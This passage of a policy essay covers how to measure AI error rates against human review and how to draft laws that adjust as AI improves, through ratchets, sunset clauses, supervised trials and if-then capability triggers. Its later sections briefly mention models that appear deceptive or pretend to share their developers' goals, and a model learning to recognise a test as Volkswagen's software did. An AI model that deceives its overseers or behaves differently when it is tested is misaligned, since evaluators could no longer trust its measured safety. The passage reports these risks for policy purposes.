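The comparison group also matters, because a machine can pass a trial without doing the job well if the people it is compared with work as hastily as the doctors at Cigna did.

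Margins can also add up if a developer compares each new version only with the one before, because every version can be slightly worse and still pass. With a margin of half a percentage point, five updates could take an error rate from 2 percent to 4.5 percent. The agency can prevent this by comparing each version with the original human process, or at least with the best version so far.

### When a good average misleads

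An average error rate counts every error equally, however much harm it does. If an official makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, each costing someone £100, and a machine makes only 5, one of which costs £50,000, the machine makes a quarter as many mistakes but does about 25 times as much damage. There is roughly an 80 percent chance that a test on 200 cases would not include the £50,000 mistake.

The 3/n bound is also weaker for small groups. If a program gets all 10,000 of its test cases right, its overall failure rate is probably below 0.03 percent. But if only 100 of those cases involved people with a certain rare condition, the bound for them is 3 percent. To lower it, the developer has to test more people with that condition, however well the program performs on average.

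Tests that Britain's Home Office published in December 2025 show how much error rates can differ between groups. The National Physical Laboratory tested the face-search software that police use with their national database. At one setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 percent. Most people in Britain are white, so an average for the whole population would have been below 1 percent. Officers check the results before acting on them, but a person comparing similar faces can make the same mistake as the software.

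A test can also leave out the people who will use the system. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used a chatbot, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than the other group. Some chatbot users left out important symptoms, and others did not pick up the right answer when the chatbot mentioned it. Tests using medical exam questions or simulated patients did not predict the drop.

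The chatbots in that experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the result is a reason to distrust any claim that a limit has gone when the only evidence comes from a model working alone. A chatbot's performance depends on what the patient types, just as the 95 percent figure for airborne radar in 1948 depended on whether a pilot could read the screen.

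### One error in every copy

The 3/n formula assumes independent trials, but copies of a program share every flaw. If a program goes wrong on 29 February, running 10,000 copies for a year without a leap day gives 10,000 years of operation without an error, but no information about that flaw.

Statisticians have a rough correction for trials that come in groups of similar cases. If each group contains *m* cases, and *r* measures how alike the cases in a group are, from 0 for not at all to 1 for identical, then *n* trials are worth only

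n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

A developer might test a program on 10,000 scans, 1,000 from each of 10 hospitals. Even if the correlation between results from the same hospital (*r*) is only 0.05, those scans provide about as much information as 196 independent ones. If the program has no failures, the test then shows a failure rate below about 1.5 percent, not below the 0.03 percent that 10,000 independent scans would show. The developer could learn more from 10 scans at each of 1,000 hospitals.

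Shared flaws can also cause many failures at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and forced hospitals to cancel appointments. If the same number of computers had crashed independently over several years, the crashes would have been a routine nuisance. Anyone who drops a human safeguard because a machine makes fewer errors on average should also consider how many errors could happen on the same day, and whether enough people would be left to take over.

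In principle, shared errors are easier to fix because one correction repairs every copy, but somebody has to recognize the error first. Many subpostmasters who complained about Horizon were told that nobody else was having trouble, so for years few realized others had the same problem.

### After an update

If a developer changes software that has a clean record, the old trials count in full as evidence about the new version only if the change could not have affected the failures in question. It is hard to be sure of that with a large neural network.

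Counting only evidence from the current software version would make it impossible to show that some limits have gone. For example, a fleet that drives 20 million miles a month and gets new software every month could never show a death rate below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate, even if its cars never killed anyone. A regulator who ignored updates altogether would make the opposite mistake and credit a new version with miles it had never driven.

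In practice, developers rely on something between the two. They can replay recorded situations through the new version and check that it still handles the ones the old version got right. This takes little effort and catches many regressions, but a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different move, and it contains only situations that have already occurred. Releasing an update to a few cars first gives better evidence but takes longer.

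The judge in the 2019 Horizon case had to assess three versions of the Post Office's software separately. He found that the original was "not remotely robust", that its 2010 replacement was better but still had many faults, and that the version introduced in 2017 was far more reliable. If the Post Office had called an expert in 2019 to show that Horizon worked, the evidence might have been accurate but useless against someone convicted in 2003, when the original version was in use.

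### The cost of waiting

People also suffer harm while regulators wait, so these difficulties aren't a conclusive argument for keeping safeguards longer. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which Kalra wrote with David Groves a year after the mileage paper, makes this case by comparing two policies for driverless cars. One allowed them on the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In nearly all of the 500 simulated futures, starting early saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

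The two RAND papers are in tension. The early policy depends on knowing that the cars are 10 percent safer, but a fleet that was 10 percent safer would have to drive about 25 billion miles before the difference in deaths could be clearly distinguished from chance. A regulator who wants to start early therefore has to act on weaker evidence, such as injury rates, and accept that the cars may turn out to be no safer.

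How bad that would be depends largely on how quickly someone would notice and whether anyone could undo the harm. If a machine approves too many small loans, the bank will see the defaults within months and can tighten the settings. A passenger's death can't be undone, though a regulator could limit the number of deaths by limiting the number of driverless cars. Delay also does harm where human review adds more errors than it removes, because people miss out on benefits they should have received during every month of further study.

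Criminal courts treat convicting an innocent person as a much worse error than acquitting a guilty one, so they require proof beyond reasonable doubt and accept that some guilty people will go free. The argument for repealing section 69 was about the expense of proving that a computer worked, which could easily be too high for a parking fine. But when a computer's figure is the main evidence that any money is missing, as in many Horizon cases, the expense of checking it is small compared with the harm of a wrongful prison sentence. Misra waited more than ten years for the Court of Appeal to clear her name.

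## How can a rule be written so that it ages well?

Evidence changes a rule only if someone has both the power and a reason to act on it. A judge found in 2019 that Horizon could create false shortfalls, and seven years later English courts still presume that computers work. Legislators can make such delays less likely by deciding in advance who will reconsider a rule and what will prompt them to do so.

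### Laws that name a technology

Legislators are often advised to avoid naming any technology in a law, and Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 shows why. It gave an electronic signature legal force if the signer used public-key cryptography, in which a secret key creates the signature and a matching public key lets anyone check it. A licensed company had to confirm whose key it was. The cryptography was sound and is still in use, but few companies sought licenses, and most people ended up signing online by typing a name or clicking a button. In 2000 Congress largely barred states from favoring one signature technology over others. That year Utah adopted a uniform act that accepts any electronic "sound, symbol, or process" meant as a signature, and in 2006 the state repealed the 1995 law.

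Scholars disagree about how general a rule's wording should be. Bert-Jaap Koops argued in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that it should be general enough to last, but only as far as people can still tell what the rule requires. Brad Greenberg is more critical of general wording in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), which deals with copyright. American copyright law covers copies made by any method "now known or later developed", so Congress regulated machines it could not imagine and left judges to work out the results. Lyria Bennett Moses points out in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that new technology can make rules obsolete, but can also leave the law uncertain, make a rule cover too much or too little, or create a need for a new rule. General wording helps with obsolescence but can add to the uncertainty.

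Technology-neutral wording does little to keep rules based on AI's limitations up to date. A duty to have a person approve "any automated decision" names no technology, and it covers a credit score from 1995 as well as a model released last month. But its assumption that the person will catch mistakes can become outdated. Drafters therefore need a way to change what the rule requires, and the techniques for doing so differ mainly in who makes the change and what prompts it.

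| Technique | Who makes the change | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| Open standard | A judge or inspector, case by case | A dispute or an inspection |
| Performance standard | The company, which picks the method | A better or cheaper method |
| Ratchet | A regulator, on a schedule | A better product on the market |
| Power to amend | A minister or agency | Their own judgment |
| Review or sunset clause | The legislature | A date |
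| Waiver or supervised trial | A regulator, for one applicant | An application |
| Advance approval of updates | The developer, within agreed limits | A planned update |
| Trigger | Whoever certifies the measurement | A measured capability or cost |

### Open standards and performance standards

The phrase "reasonable care" let judges take account of radios and radar without an amendment to the rule. Regulators often use a similar phrase, "state of the art". Germany's nuclear law, for example, allows a reactor only if the builder has taken the precautions that the current state of science and technology requires. A court reviewing the licence for a reactor at Kalkar doubted that parliament could leave so much to officials. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the wording, reasoning that rigid safety rules would hold back technical progress and the protection of the public.

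In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December. According to the explanatory part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider's safeguards are adequate if they align with "the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. As filters improve, providers have to improve theirs. Without the second condition, providers with poor filters would comply if the whole industry's filters were poor, much as the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* argued that matching the rest of the industry was enough. The weakness is that a small provider may not know what the best companies do, especially if they keep their methods secret, and may find out only from an investigation.

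A performance standard tells companies what result they must achieve, but failures can take years to appear. New Zealand's 1992 building code required walls to keep out water that could damage the building, and let builders choose how. Many used new cladding over untreated timber. The leaks stayed hidden for years, and builders put up thousands more houses the same way before owners found the rot. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that 42,000 homes had the problem and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

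A performance standard works only if someone can measure the result before the damage spreads, which can be difficult with decisions about people. A bank learns when it has lent to someone who can't repay, but not when its software rejects someone who would have repaid. A performance standard for lending would need a way to find those mistaken rejections, such as lending to a random sample of the people the software rejects.

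### Ratchets

A performance standard, such as the human-driver benchmark for cars, also stays at the same level while machines improve. Japan's Top Runner program, which began in 1999, was designed to avoid this. For each type of appliance, officials take the efficiency of the most efficient model on sale, adjust it for expected progress, and require each manufacturer's sales to average that level by a target year, usually three to ten years away. They later repeat the process with the new most efficient model.

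Manufacturers generally met or beat the targets. According to Japan's economy ministry, room air conditioners became 67.8 percent more efficient between 1997 and 2004, compared with the 66.1 percent officials had expected. Refrigerators improved by 55.2 percent between 1998 and 2004, compared with an expected 30.5 percent, and computers by 99.1 percent between 1997 and 2005, compared with an expected 83 percent. Computers were improving quickly anyway, so the program didn't cause all of these gains, and the targets that companies beat by a wide margin may have been too easy. Japan also had to change the way it rated refrigerators in 2006 because they used much more electricity in homes than the ratings implied.

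A regulator could treat driverless cars the same way, by taking the lowest injury rate on the road today as the average that every company must reach in, say, 2031. A company with a mediocre system would have several years to catch up, and passengers would not be stuck with it indefinitely. However, the rule would burden the leading company less than its rivals. Without a clear leader, each company would have a reason to hold back a much better system, since releasing it would raise everyone's target, including its own.

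### Powers to amend

A legislature can let an agency rewrite part of a law. The 1998 US law on children's online privacy lists the kinds of personal information it protects and allows the Federal Trade Commission to add others. The commission added photographs, voice recordings, location data and tracking identifiers in 2013, and biometric data such as voiceprints in 2025. Congress never had to change the definition itself. But even this easier route took about six years for the second change, which came from a review the commission began in 2019.

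Legislators don't like to give this power away entirely. Under the EU regulation of 2026, the Commission holds its powers to amend parts of the AI Act, including the compute threshold, for five years at a time. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can each revoke a power at any time. Each change must wait three months, or six if either body wants longer, and either can block it during that time.

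California lawmakers left state agencies less power to update the rules with each attempt to regulate AI developers. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which was vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covers, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The version that became law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department took public comments until June 2026, and lawmakers must pass a new statute to adopt any changes it recommends.

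The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Outside verification would be an improvement, since most leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned California in comments on a draft policy report (2025) that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete.

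The review is also narrow, because the department must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier". Its advice will therefore tend to raise the threshold as training runs grow. The same law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation, but no agency has the job of saying when that has happened.

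### Review and sunset clauses

A duty to review a rule doesn't ensure that anything changes. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that nine agencies had reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by law usually led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to changes more often. The GDPR requires the European Commission to evaluate it every four years. The Commission did so in 2020 and 2024, each time a month or two late, and neither report proposed rewriting the article on automated decisions. The Commission proposed that in November 2025, outside the review cycle, as part of a wider package to reduce bureaucracy.

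Lawmakers do sometimes update their rules. The EU must keep the AI Act's list of banned practices under review, and it added the ban on sexual images two years after adopting the Act. But lawmakers were responding to a public scandal, and a requirement that has slowly become pointless rarely gets that kind of attention.

A sunset clause is harder to ignore because the law lapses if nobody acts. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, wants all future AI regulations to include one. Congress put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It made fourteen permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two for a limited time. The expiry dates did force votes, but the last two powers lapsed in March 2020 because Congress and the president could not agree on terms, not because anyone had shown the powers were unnecessary.

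An expiry date helps whoever wants the law to end, since they need only block its renewal. It is therefore risky for a safeguard such as human review, because the agencies and companies that pay for the review would benefit if it lapsed. Expiry dates suit exemptions better. If a law exempts some AI systems because they are too weak to do harm, the exemption could expire every two years unless developers show that the systems are still too weak. Developers have the evidence and would then have a reason to produce it.

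### Trials and planned updates

A regulator can also suspend a rule for one company and observe the results. In January 2026 Utah agreed to let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The plan left out drugs for pain and ADHD, and doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. Even if doctors found no errors in those 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be about 1.2 percent (3/250). That rate may be acceptable for renewing a drug the patient already takes, but the 250 checks would be a weak basis for letting the system start new treatments.

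Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has run supervised trials of financial products since 2016. Researchers led by Giulio Cornelli of the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that companies raised about 15 percent more capital in the two years after entering a trial. That helped the companies, but it doesn't show whether their customers benefited. Companies that volunteer for trials may be unusually careful, and they know the regulator is watching, so a good result is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole.

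The FDA can approve changes to a medical device in advance, an approach meant for software that changes often. A manufacturer normally needs new authorization for a significant change, but since December 2022 a statute has let it submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result would count as a pass, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without asking again. The agency had already tried this in February 2020, when it authorized Caption Health's software for helping medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, along with the company's plan for future changes.

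A plan of this kind would help with some of the problems that updates cause. If every new version must do at least as well as the original on the same test, small losses can't accumulate across versions. But a plan covers only changes the company foresaw. It may let a developer retrain a program on more scans but not replace it with a different kind of model. The largest improvements in AI have often come from such replacements. Reusing one test for every update is also risky, because developers gradually learn what scores well on it.

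### Duties that start when a capability appears

Most of these techniques rely on someone noticing that machines have changed. A trigger instead states the condition in the law itself. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, worked out a version for dangerous AI models that he calls if-then commitments (Karnofsky, 2024). If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay release if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company would need safeguards that stop users from getting such help and security that protects the model from theft.

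If-then commitments have political as well as technical appeal. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) points out that people who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on what to do if it arrives. At the time, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would publish them.

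The commitments have since had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold, though it had not shown that the model had. A duty that applies when danger can't be ruled out is better designed than one that starts only on proof of danger, which a developer could avoid by testing badly.

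But a company can rewrite a voluntary commitment when it becomes burdensome. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its executives argued that stopping would not help if competitors carried on. They may be right, which suggests that the "then" part of an if-then rule needs to bind all leading companies at once, and only governments can arrange that.

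The "if" part has also been hard to apply. METR's reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, suggests conditions for pausing AI development that a careful person might have written in 2020, such as a model showing what looks like deceptive behavior or pretending to share its developers' goals. It argues that models have now met or nearly met these conditions, so companies should pause. One could reply that researchers have since learned how to study such behavior, and that some of it turned out to be less dangerous than it sounded. But anyone allowed to reinterpret a condition after a model has met it can find a reason why it doesn't count. A condition that names a test, a score and a tester leaves less room for reinterpretation.

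SB 53 gave such commitments some legal force. Large developers must publish the capability thresholds they use and the protections they will apply, and must follow their own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each company chooses its own thresholds and protections, and can change them if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

Singer and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, defend this as a first step. They describe a dilemma in which acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and waiting could leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease it by producing evidence for later laws. Some of those laws may come soon. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a report, published on 18 November, which recommends that the state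 set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout development, and gain the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors and to order a model shut down in an emergency. The legislature has not yet acted on these proposals.

Independent testing matters because a company that tests its own products can cheat. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software recognized the test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers were the first outsiders to see the discrepancy, when they measured the exhaust while driving. An AI model may learn to recognize a test even if nobody intends it to, so a capability trigger also needs measurements from ordinary use.

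### Duties that start when compliance is cheap

A different trigger depends on the cost of compliance. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, Cullen O'Keefe of LawAI and the law professor Kevin Frazier argue that AI will do much of the work of complying with regulations, such as paperwork. Legislators could therefore pass a law now that takes effect only when AI tools can largely automate compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier call this an "automatability trigger". It should reduce the harm from regulating too early and help small companies, which struggle most with fixed compliance costs.

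In a Lawfare article, O'Keefe and Frazier admit that a regulation would still impose costs if it made a company move resources away from their most productive use. A duty to delay a release, for instance, costs a company whatever it loses by waiting, however cheaply software fills in the forms.

The larger difficulty is that the trigger depends only on the cost side of the Hand formula. Suppose a safety duty would cost a company $10 million a year today, and AI halves that cost every year. The harm the duty would prevent is worth $4 million a year today and doubles annually as models become more capable. The duty is worth imposing after about eight months, when its cost falls below the harm it would prevent. A trigger set at a cost of $1 million would delay the duty for more than three years. If the harm were instead steady at $500,000 a year, the same trigger would impose the duty while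 it still cost twice as much as the harm it prevented.

A legislature could reduce the first error by setting a latest date for the duty to start, or by letting either low compliance costs or a dangerous capability trigger it. Under the second option, the duty would apply to a dangerous model even if compliance was still expensive.

Measuring the cost also raises conflicts of interest, because the companies that would carry the duty know best what it costs and gain from overstating it. Some of them also make the AI systems that would automate the work, so a laboratory with an excellent compliance tool might keep quiet about it, or advertise it to burden its rivals. An outside body could reduce the problem by having the available tools prepare real filings and asking auditors whether the results are acceptable. The auditors would also have to check that the filings were still worth reading,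 since compliance also becomes cheaper when a program writes a plausible risk assessment in a minute without anyone assessing the risk.

### The EU's postponement

The EU recently considered a trigger and rejected it. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Companies were expected to rely on technical standards that the Commission had requested from two European standards bodies in 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

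In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the duties to readiness. The duties would start six months after it decided that adequate support was available in the case of systems such as hiring software, and twelve months after in the case of AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If it never decided, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. In *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), a discussion paper, the Council of the EU asked the member states whether they supported this, wanted a stronger role in judging readiness, or preferred a timetable that did not depend on readiness.

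Lawmakers chose the fixed timetable and turned the two fallback dates into the starting dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as replacing the Commission's "readiness-linked stop-the-clock mechanism". The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to begin. The stated reasons for the delay were late standards, the late appointment of national authorities and the resulting costs, none of which concerns how well AI systems perform.

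With fixed dates, nobody has to certify anything, and companies that help to write the standards gain nothing from working slowly. But fixed dates also rule out an earlier start, which the Commission's plan would have allowed as soon as the support was ready. The chance of that seems to have been small, since by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards. Lawmakers who have moved a fixed date once can also move it again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only bought itself time. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date doesn't change that.

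The transitional rule may do more lasting damage. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. One sale before the duties begin exempts later units of the same type and model. A company can therefore keep selling an old hiring program without meeting the new requirements, but it must meet all of them if it replaces the program with a much better one. This could keep the worst software in use. Lawmakers could have avoided the problem by giving every exemption an end date, as they did for public authorities.

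### Redrafting a human-approval rule

Suppose the law for the benefits agency described earlier reads, "An official must approve every decision that an automated system makes on a claim." The law gives no reason for this requirement, so nobody can tell when it has served its purpose. A version that could adjust to better machines might read as follows.

1. *Purpose.* Officials review automated decisions in order to correct errors. Claimants also have a right to a hearing and to know who is responsible, however accurate the system is.
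2. *Starting point.* An official must approve every automated decision.
3. *Relaxing.* The agency may stop reviewing a class of claims if a published trial shows that the error rate without review is at most half a percentage point higher than with it. A body that the agency did not choose must run the trial on the version in use, give reviewers enough time to read each file, and report the results for each main group of claimants. The agency must keep up review for any group that fails the test.
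4. *Tightening.* Each year two officials who have not seen the system's answers must separately decide a random sample of 1,000 unreviewed claims, and a third must settle any disagreement. If the system was wrong on 30 or more, review of the whole class resumes. It also resumes if the developer makes a change outside a plan that the regulator has approved, or if the agency doesn't publish the results.
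5. *What stays.* Any claimant may put her case, free of charge, to an official who can reverse the decision. Every refusal must give reasons and name the senior official who answers for the system.

The agency's first machine got 10 percent of 10,000 claims wrong, and review cut the errors from 1,000 to 670. Dropping review would raise the error rate by 3.3 percentage points, so clause 3 would not allow it. The better machine got only 200 wrong and marked 1,100 claims as doubtful. It made 100 errors among the other 8,900 claims, and having an official review them all would raise that to 304. The agency could stop reviewing those claims and keep reviewing the doubtful ones. The harm from reviewing the 8,900 is so large that a trial with about 500 claims in each group would usually be enough to show it, although checking small groups of claimants would take more claims.

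The number in clause 4 comes from the same example. Reading every file starts to help when the machine's error rate passes about 4.8 percent. At its present rate of 1.1 percent on unreviewed claims, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 11 errors and would almost never contain 30 by chance. At 4.8 percent, it would contain about 48, and fewer than 30 would be very unlikely. Including the double readings and the doubtful claims, the officials would read about 3,250 files a year instead of 10,000.

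Clause 3 requires enough time for each file because the agency could otherwise make review look useless by rushing it. A reviewer with 1.2 seconds per file, like the doctors at Cigna, would correct almost nothing, and the machine alone would pass easily. The agency also loses its permission if it stops publishing results, because the relaxed rule saves it money and it has little reason to look for problems.

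Clause 5 doesn't refer to error rates, so no trial can remove it. The legislature could still amend it if, for example, claimants came to prefer a hearing before a machine. But it would have to do so openly, and the agency could not later claim that reviewers who added errors had been there to protect claimants' dignity.

The figures in clauses 3 and 4 will also become outdated. They depend on how many errors this agency's officials correct and how many they add, and both may change if officials lose practice. The legislature could put the figures in a schedule that a minister may amend, subject to a veto like the one the EU uses. An agency too small to run a trial would have to keep full review or, if another agency serves similar claimants, rely on that agency's trial of the same version.
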